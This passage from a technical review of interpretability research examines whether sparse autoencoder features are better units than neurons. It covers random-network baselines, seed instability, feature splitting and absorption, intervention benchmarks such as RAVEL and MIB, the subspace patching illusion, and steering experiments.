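The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored relatively low when the models were small, and that the gap with trained networks narrowed in larger models. Both groups found that SAEs trained on random networks mostly learn single-token features. Bricken and colleagues did not count these as a rich structure, but even a simple feature can get a high automated score if its description is accurate. The results may also differ because Heap and colleagues studied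 the residual stream, which carries token embeddings forward directly, while Bricken and colleagues studied MLP activations.

One feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows that a high score may mean little. Its strongest activations are all on the token "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. The feature is easy to predict because it responds to the word whatever its meaning. By contrast, a feature from the trained model responds to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, which requires some use of context.

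Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy, which is 0 if all of a feature's activity falls on one token and rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased in later layers of trained models, while in random models it was generally lower and did not increase in the same way. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An average score does not separate these features from the single-token ones.

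As Heap and colleagues state, these results do not show that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They also don't measure the gap between SAE features and neurons, because the comparison includes only SAE scores. To find out whether that gap depends on training, researchers would also have to rate the neurons of a random network.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline they fixed the decoder at random directions, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

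The SAEs were trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, an automated test measured how often a language model could distinguish 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. The normal SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The baselines also came close to the normal SAE on tests of whether features detect and control known concepts.

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name implies. In this 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. If training moves that direction to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction, it still satisfies the constraint, but its similarity to the feature rises to about 0.6. The encoder is also free to learn, and the automated test measures only when a feature is active, which the encoder determines.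 The 0.88 therefore shows that the score is a poor check on decoder directions, but not that random activity patterns are as interpretable as learned ones.

The fixed encoder is a better test of that, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Some of them still had descriptions of abstract concepts. This fits the earlier experiments with random directions, where the inputs that activate a direction most strongly often look coherent.

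Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" normal SAEs. Across their repeated runs, normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstructing activations, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts, and 20 of 30 on editing them. But the gaps were often small, so a good result on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

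In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and some features were far more common than others. Three of the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

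### Different seeds and different amounts of data

If SAEs uncover a network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

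In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with different seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose.

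| Study | Network and location | What differed | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward block | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | Seed | About 75% on average in any one other SAE |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 5 million or 50 million tokens, against 500 million | 28% or 47% (ReLU SAE); 2% or 29% (BatchTopK SAE) |

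The percentages are not directly comparable, because the networks and dictionaries differ and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoders to match. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew but rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those of Bricken and colleagues, than among TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of features recurred in smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2.

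Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had excellent descriptions. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A high rating therefore does not show that another training run would find the same feature, although features that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average.

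Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE's scores can level off long before its features stop changing. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens often came close to the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million, on reconstruction and several other tests. Feature descriptions sometimes scored higher for SAEs trained on less data. But the share of features that matched the reference was still rising at 50 million tokens. Because they compared each SAE with a single reference, their results don't show how well two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would agree.

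Neurons don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the same layer of a given network gets the same neurons, even if those neurons are hard to interpret.

#### Which features fail to recur

Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Unstable features, those found in at most 5% of the other SAEs, were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

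Unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to the model. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The stable features were active only about two and a half times as often, so the difference in frequency does not explain this.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE learns the three axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and another learns these directions:

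(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

Both sets span the same subspace, and the directions within each set are orthogonal. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the usual threshold no feature appears in both sets.

In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable features from different SAEs occupied approximately the same subspace, so they are not pure noise. But that subspace was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the residual stream's, so we learn little about what a feature represents from knowing that it lies there. A reproducible subspace also doesn't show that each direction within it is one of the network's concepts, since labeling the directions from two SAEs would produce two different sets of labels.

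Researchers can make dictionaries more stable by selecting features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal SAE.

### Feature splitting

The features also depend on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In the one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 512 SAE features had one feature for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

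The three base64 features marked real distinctions, which the autoencoder's training had not specified. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The digit feature was useful for prediction because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is unlikely to be followed by another. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

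Splitting also occurs in large models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million SAE features on Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Each feature can be monosemantic at its own level of detail, so a rating cannot show which dictionary has the right units. Larger dictionaries also waste more capacity. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in the largest.

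Bricken and colleagues suggest that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise groups of them. If so, splitting is harmless, because a researcher can choose a coarse dictionary for an overview and a finer one for detail. But they noticed that features could merge as well as split between dictionaries, so the dictionaries do not form a simple tree.

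### Feature absorption

In ordinary feature splitting, the new features together cover what the old one did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a general feature remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some cases of its concept because a more specific feature responds to them instead.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a network represents "begins with L" along direction a and "lion" along direction b, at right angles to a. The token "lion" activates both at strength 1, so its vector is a + b. An SAE with one feature for each direction has a penalty of 2λ on this token. If its "lion" feature points along (a + b)/√2, that feature alone can rebuild the vector at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "begins with L" feature can then stay inactive on "lion" while still responding to "lamp"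 and "letter".

Suppose a text contains 1,000 tokens that begin with L, and 50 of them are "lion". The general feature is active on the other 950 and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, so it looks perfectly monosemantic, but its sensitivity is 95%. An automated test would probably miss the failure on "lion", because all the activating passages would fit the description "words that begin with L" and few of the randomly chosen inactive passages would contain "lion".

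The gap matters when a researcher uses the feature to explain the model's behaviour. Setting the feature to zero would have no effect on how the model spells "lion", and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter for that word. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in which an absorbing feature carried the first-letter information to the output while the first-letter feature was inactive. In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that the missing cases can be arbitrary, so a researcher could not predict them from the feature's description.

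Chanin and colleagues measured how common such gaps were by training a linear classifier to detect each first letter and comparing it with the closest feature in each of the Gemma Scope SAEs. None of the SAEs did as well as the classifiers. First-letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. So the setting that makes features look most monosemantic also made them miss more instances of their concept. Chanin and colleagues could reduce absorption by adjusting such settings, but could not eliminate it. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce it.

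### Whether SAEs find canonical units

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find a network's canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested two parts of this idea.

Researchers tested whether a smaller SAE's features were complete by adding features from a larger SAE. Some could replace features the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its performance when added, which showed that they carried information it had missed. To test whether features could be broken down, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many features from large SAEs were combinations of features from a smaller one.

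The second result is a problem for the idea that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features. If the sparsity penalty favors using one unit for a common combination of features, a larger dictionary has room for more combinations as well as more basic features. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less than smaller ones did, rather than converging.

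These two results show that a researcher cannot treat the features from one SAE as the network's own set of features, but they don't prove that networks lack basic features. An SAE can miss features that exist. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from known features confined to a small subspace, and their SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for a different method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space.

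### Evidence that features reflect the model

Features might reflect the text rather than the network. Bricken and colleagues' main reply is that their features' effects on the output match the features' descriptions. An SAE receives no information about these effects in training, so the match must come from how the network's later weights use each direction. Heap and colleagues' score leaves out this evidence because it uses only the text that activates a feature.

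Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied how features affect the output of larger models. They multiplied each SAE feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights to list the tokens that the feature promotes. They selected features with coherent lists, such as variants of "freezing" and "cold", and set them to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each one with a comparison feature that was active at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length, but had no coherent list. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the coherent feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing the comparison feature did.

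This confirms that the predicted effects occur when the model runs. It is less informative about the ratings, because Liu and Deng chose the features by their output weights and did not test whether descriptions based on activating text would have predicted the same effects. On average, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models passed their coherence test, though that share depends on the thresholds they chose.

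Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the influence of the autoencoder more directly. They studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and were suspected by many researchers to be by-products of training. They removed the subspace that these features span from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features depend on something in the residual stream.

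Some dense features appear to be real directions that affect the model's output, but they are not monosemantic because the concept they track changes between texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from press conferences in another. When Sun and colleagues strengthened such features, the model's text usually moved towards the concept that the feature had tracked in that passage. A language model that compared the results with examples from other passages usually could not identify which feature they matched. These features may track whatever the current topic is.

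Bricken and colleagues also point to features that recur in different networks. When they matched every feature in the dictionary to one from their second one-layer transformer, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Part of this gap may exist because each feature had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Both networks also learned from the same text, so a feature that reflects only the text would recur too. Recurrence is good evidence that a feature is not an accident of one training run, but establishing that the network uses the feature requires testing its effects on the output.

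### Consequences for the four claims

The existence claim still holds after all of these controls. The Arabic-script feature responds to many different tokens, unlike most features from random networks, and other features' failure to recur is not evidence against it.

People and language models can still describe SAE features more easily than neurons, but part of this advantage may come from features that track single tokens, which SAEs also find in networks with random weights. This objection applies less to the blind ratings of the one-layer model than to the automated scores, because the blind ratings were based partly on each unit's effect on the output.

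The controls most weaken the claim that monosemantic units make better mediators. Because of absorption, a feature can be perfectly specific and still account for only part of a behaviour, and changing the seed or dictionary size can produce different units for the same network. This matters less for a model's overall predictions, because unstable features have a limited effect on them, but an explanation of one behaviour may depend on the cases that a feature misses.

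None of these experiments is evidence for or against the claim about why researchers turned from neurons to directions. Most of them appeared after that shift had begun, so they could not have influenced the initial decision.

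## Tests against known concepts: intervention, detection and steering

In the rating studies, researchers start with a unit and look for a concept that describes it. Other studies start with a known concept, such as the country a city is in, and identify the units that represent it. This lets researchers compare neurons, SAE features and other directions on the same task without having to describe them. Most of these studies also change the units and measure the effect on the output, which directly tests whether monosemantic units are better mediators.

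### Swapping one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced a widely used test of this kind in *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. A method passes if it finds units that carry one fact about a city without also carrying another. The test relies on interchange interventions, in which a researcher gives some units the values they have on a different input. To move Paris to Japan while leaving its continent alone, a researcher would:

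1. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the activation vector at the token "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. Run the model on "Paris is a city in the country of" and pause at the token "Paris" in the same layer.
3. Give the supposed country units their Tokyo values, leave all other units alone, and let the model finish. It should answer "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement in "Paris is a city in the continent of". The model should still answer "Europe".

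If the chosen units also encode the continent, the model will answer "Asia" in step 4. When testing continent units, the researcher instead expects the answers "France" and "Asia".

The intervention is meant to make the model represent Paris as being in Japan but still in Europe. A model that infers the continent from the country would fail this test no matter how well the researcher chose the units. A low score is therefore informative about the units only if another method does well on the same model and layer.

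When the candidates are a fixed list of neurons or SAE features, researchers usually select them by training a mask, which gives each unit a number *s* between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − s) · (value on Paris) + s · (value on Tokyo)

Training adjusts the mask until the model gives the expected answers. It also gradually pushes each *s* to 0 or 1, so that each unit ends up either swapped or left alone.

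Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the units themselves. It rotates the activation space and swaps coordinates along the new axes. For a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_Paris + (d · (h_Tokyo − h_Paris)) · d

Training adjusts d to produce the expected answers. DAS is supervised because the researcher specifies the concept and training builds directions to fit it.

The two-neuron layer from the French and football example shows what the rotation can achieve. Suppose the layer stores country along (0.6, 0.8) and continent along (0.8, −0.6). One city has the vector (3, 4), so its country value is 5 and its continent value is 0. Another has (4, −3), so its country value is 0 and its continent value is 5. The aim is to give the first city the second city's country value without changing its continent value. Swapping only the second neuron gives (3, −3), which changes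 the country value to −0.6 but also changes the continent value to 4.2. Swapping only the first neuron, or both, also changes the continent value. Swapping along (0.6, 0.8) gives (0, 0), which changes the country value to 0 and leaves the continent value at 0.

### Four SAEs for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied this test to four publicly available SAEs. They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model knew, and intervened on the residual stream at the city's token. These are the results for layer 1 when the aim was to change the country:

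| Units | Country answers correct | Continent answers correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Residual stream coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

The OpenAI SAE did slightly better than the coordinates in layer 1 and slightly worse in layer 5. The other three SAEs did worse than the coordinates in both layers.

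Despite an average of about 70%, the coordinates hardly separated country from continent, and the best SAE did no better. The mask swapped 89% of the coordinates to change the country and only 12% to change the continent. In both cases, the model got nearly all the country questions right and about half the continent questions. Swapping the whole vector would also change the country correctly, and would leave the continent correct whenever both cities were on the same continent.

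Some of the SAEs also failed because they reconstructed activations poorly. Swapping SAE features means replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which loses information. With the Bloom SAE's reconstruction in layer 1, GPT-2 small answered only about half of the questions correctly before any swap, so that SAE could not have scored well whatever its features represented. Poor reconstruction doesn't explain the OpenAI SAE's failure, because its reconstruction preserved 95% of the answers.

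DAS scored about 95% throughout the first seven layers, so the model stores a city's country and continent separably. But DAS found large subspaces rather than a single "country direction". In layer 1, it swapped 76% of its rotated axes to change the country and 21% to change the continent, which is nearly 600 and about 160 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The training and test pairs also came from the same 40 cities, so DAS may have partly learned facts about those cities.

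### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark whose first author also led the survey, made the same comparison on more tasks and larger models. They wrote down a simple algorithm for each task and looked for units that carry one of its variables:

- **RAVEL:** a city's country, continent or language.
- **Multiple choice (MCQA):** the position of the correct option among four, and the letter that labels it, in simple questions about the colours of objects.
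- **ARC Easy:** the same two variables in school science questions.
- **Two-digit addition:** whether there is a one to carry.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** the name and position of the subject in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

The score is the percentage of interventions after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. Each cell below gives the score averaged over layers, first for Gemma 2 2B and then for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the effect of swapping the entire activation vector.

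| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent (RAVEL) | 75, 75 | 66, 68 | 64, 64 | 48, 53 |
| Country (RAVEL) | 57, 58 | 53, 53 | 49, 50 | 49, 47 |
| Answer position (MCQA) | 77, 77 | 63, 66 | 51, 58 | 44, 46 |
| Answer position (ARC Easy) | 76, 74 | 63, 69 | 54, 55 | 43, 47 |
| Carried one (addition) | 31, 54 | 33, 47 | 32, 38 | 29, 35 |

Across all tasks, DAS did better than neurons in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was addition in Gemma 2, where every method performed at chance. SAE features scored 1 to 14 points below neurons in all 16 comparisons that included them. Using each method's best layer instead of the average, SAE features beat neurons in three cases, each by one point.

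The "neurons" in this benchmark are coordinates of the residual stream or, for the IOI task, of attention head outputs. Neither has a privileged basis, so SAE features failed to beat axes that are close to arbitrary. That is a worse result for them than losing to MLP neurons would have been. The benchmark did not test MLP neurons, so DAS's success against these axes doesn't show that it would beat MLP neurons.

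### Supervision and monosemanticity

Because DAS performed best, Mueller and colleagues conclude that non-basis-aligned directions are "generally better units of analysis" than the original coordinates. Their conclusion resembles the survey's caption, but DAS directions do well because training fits them to the task, whether or not they are monosemantic. Mueller and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since DAS is the only method in the comparison that learns its features with supervision.

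A DAS direction could encode which country a city is in on the benchmark's prompts and also respond to many unrelated things in ordinary text. These benchmarks would not detect this, because they test directions only on task-related prompts. For a large subspace like those in GPT-2 small, it isn't clear what it would mean to respond to only one concept.

MIB also tested the directions found by principal component analysis, which lie off the neuron axes but are learned without supervision. Like SAE features, they generally failed to improve on the coordinates, so being off-axis isn't enough to explain the advantage either. The results support the claim that good off-axis mediators exist, but not that monosemanticity makes them good.

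These tests use only known concepts, so they cannot measure an SAE's ability to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. DAS lacks this advantage because a researcher must name the concept and supply the right answers in advance.

More flexible supervised methods have since raised the scores further. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. One team entered two extensions of DAS. The simpler one adds a nonlinear function, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler version raised average RAVEL scores from 75 to 84 for continent, 58 to 70 for country and 63 to 72 for language. Gains were smaller on multiple choice, and there were none on addition.

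Arad and colleagues warn that highly expressive methods of this kind can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. Training may then teach the method to solve the task itself instead of revealing how the model solves it. They call for more controls to rule this out.

### The subspace patching illusion

Ordinary linear directions can also give misleading results. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping values along a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion. (It is unrelated to the illusion in BERT, which came from looking only at top examples.)

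They illustrate it with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden neurons. With suitable weights, it works like this:

- Neuron 1 equals x, but the output ignores it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output would respond if it changed.
- Neuron 3 equals x and determines the output.

Suppose the output is 2 · (neuron 2) + neuron 3. An input of 1 gives the hidden vector (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and the output 5.

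The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) mixes neurons 1 and 2 and leaves out neuron 3. Swapping along v from the second input into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping neuron 3 gives the same output, so a researcher could conclude that v carries x to the output. Yet neuron 2 is 0 for every input, and swapping neurons 1 and 2 completely gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output unchanged.

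The direction v works because neuron 1 varies with the input and neuron 2 is connected to the output, though neither does both. A swap along v uses the variation in neuron 1 to change neuron 2. DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, so it may well select a direction like this if one exists.

Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, then swapping values along the first part alone. In the example, that part is neuron 2's axis, where both inputs have the value 0, so the swap does nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. A direction that really mediates the behavior should keep most of its effect under this swap. They also compare how much the two parts vary across inputs, since a part that hardly varies is probably dormant.

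The same thing happened in a real language model on the IOI task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which reviews the dispute, swapping one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP increased it by 8%. The second swap also replaced that direction, so the direction's large effect can't be how the MLP normally contributes to the task.

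Checking for unusually large changes would not catch the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that swapping along one direction never moves the vector further than swapping the whole vector. In the three-neuron example, the illusory swap moves the vector by about 2.8, while the two natural vectors are about 5.7 apart.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS and similar methods. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive, desirable explanations can also meet it. The proposed tests could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated, but they credit the original paper with advancing the field.

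Even if the definition is too broad, the three-neuron example proves that a successful swap does not establish which pathway a model normally uses. This matters mainly to someone who wants to explain the model's output rather than only control it. The example does not show how much the problem affects DAS's scores on RAVEL and MIB. A DAS direction often beats a whole-vector swap there legitimately, because swapping the whole vector also changes facts that should stay the same. To look for the illusion, researchers would have to compare the two swaps only on the questions whose answers should change.

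Neurons could in principle mislead in the same way, since a residual stream coordinate could combine a dormant direction with a disconnected one, as v does. But DAS has many more chances to find a misleading direction, because it can search every direction in the space, while a mask can only choose among the existing coordinates.

### Results that favour SAE features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) got much more favourable results for SAE features in *The Knowledge Microscope*. They gave Gemma 2 models factual prompts such as "The capital of Flanders is", set either SAE features or MLP neurons to zero, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. An existing method had identified the neurons as important for each fact. Removing residual stream SAE features reduced the probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the reduction from removing neurons. Removing one highly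 active feature reduced it by about 60%, around three times as much as removing one neuron.

The comparison favours SAE features because of how the researchers removed them. They set the features to zero, rebuilt the activation vector from the remaining ones, and compared the result with the original, unreconstructed run. Any damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction therefore counts as an effect of the removed features. They removed neurons by setting them to zero directly, which adds no reconstruction error. A fairer test would compare the SAE's reconstruction with and without the features.

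Chen and colleagues also tested monosemanticity by selecting units associated with five kinds of fact, such as official languages and employers, and varying the share of those facts in a set of 2,591 prompts. The SAE features became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active even when it was zero. This fits the claim that the features are more specific. But SAE training forces features to be inactive on most inputs, so the test does not show whether the difference comes from sparsity or from a match with the right concept.

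Their most persuasive result comes from editing the models' weights. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them by setting selected MLP weights to zero. They selected the weights using SAE features in one version of the edit and neurons in the other.

| Outcome (higher is better) | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to reveal the erased fact | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
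| Still fails when the question is rephrased | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |

Reconstruction error cannot explain this result, because the edited model runs without the SAE. But part of the improvement may come from making smaller edits, since the feature-guided method could change individual weights, while the neuron method deleted whole columns of the weight matrix.

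Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with residual stream coordinates on labelled concepts, such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions. They scored each feature or coordinate by how much its activation distribution differs between concepts, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. On five datasets, Gemma 2 2B's coordinates averaged between 0.31 and 0.41, and the features of one large SAE averaged between 0.45 and 0.71.

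The scoring rule gives SAE features an advantage. A unit active on only one of the concepts automatically scores 1, and a feature can achieve this simply by being active very rarely. The coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they can't benefit this way. The paper doesn't report how much of the gap this accounts for.

Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to make the model fail on one concept while leaving the others intact. Their own method weakens an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept. In a named-entity classification task, applying this method to SAE features in Gemma lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points on the target concept and by 3 points on the others. Applying it to coordinates lowered accuracy by 9 points on the target and 1 point on the others. Across four SAEs for Gemma, the method was more selective with SAE features than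 with coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons.

SAE features lost their advantage under the simplest intervention, which sets the most active units for a concept to zero, and did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. On parts of speech in Gemma, zeroing the features damaged every concept about equally, which would not happen if each removed feature represented only one concept. The features therefore contain separable information about the concepts, but using it requires looking at how active each feature is.

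In a second model, a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the more selective edits also did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. The researchers' own method raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 with SAE features, but by less than 0.3 with coordinates.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test the units on different tasks. A researcher can erase a fact by disrupting something the model needs to recall it, but replacing the fact with another requires units that carry all of the relevant information and little else. If a feature misses some cases of its concept, as happens in feature absorption, removing it may still have a large effect, but the swap will be incomplete.

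Reconstruction error also affects scores in opposite ways in the two kinds of test. It causes wrong answers, which lower the SAE's score in Chaudhary and Geiger's swaps but raise it in the factual recall experiment of Chen and colleagues, where wrong answers are the goal.

The studies also differ in which neurons they compare with SAE features. Chen and colleagues used small sets of MLP neurons selected by another method. In the swapping tests, a trained mask could choose any number of residual stream coordinates, and in GPT-2 small it sometimes chose nearly all of them. A large set of coordinates can carry a concept even if no single one represents it. When SAE features lose to such a set, that doesn't show they are individually less monosemantic than neurons, but it does undermine the claim that their monosemanticity makes them more useful for changing a known concept.

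### Detecting concepts

Some researchers use SAE features to detect a concept without intervening on the model. They usually use sparse probing, which means picking the few features that best distinguish examples with the concept from examples without it, then training a simple classifier on those features. If each SAE feature represents one concept, a few features should be enough, and the classifier should need little training data.

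In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers based on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve on standard classifiers, which read the model's activations directly. They focused on conditions where good features should help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, mislabelled examples, and test data that differ from the training data. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard classifiers did not produce consistent improvements.

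Like DAS, the standard classifiers can combine all the coordinates in whatever way suits the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore show that SAE features add little when labelled examples are already available. Their result does not show that single neurons detect concepts as well as single features do.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. The best-known demonstration of an SAE feature's influence used the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues fixed this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to the altered model, under the name Golden Gate Claude.

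Other features had more complicated effects. One responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. Holding its activation at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output of buggy code as if the bug weren't there. Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, and strengthening it made the model treat a multiplication function as addition.

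As in the one-layer model, effects that match a feature's description are good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. But these interventions were far outside the normal range. No text makes a feature ten times as active as its maximum, and SAE features of this kind are never negative. The demonstrations also used hand-picked features and did not compare them with neurons or directions learned in other ways.

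*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing both steering and detection on Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation vector for text without the concept from the average for text with it. This difference is an off-axis direction, and finding it requires only labelled examples. SAE features were not competitive on either task. As in MIB, directions did well when researchers built them for a particular concept.

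A feature can also match a concept without affecting the output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules. In a language of arithmetic expressions, they found an SAE feature that was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Fixing the feature at zero, or at its largest positive or negative value, did not change how many expressions the model produced. Intervening on a feature for adjectives in a simplified version of English also had no effect.

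These features are close to ideal by the standard of monosemanticity, since each tracks a single known property of the input. Menon and colleagues conclude that SAE training should reward causal effects directly instead of assuming that interpretable features will have them. Their transformers had only two layers, so such features may be more or less common in large language models. The experiments also don't rule out that other features carried the same information and made up for the change.

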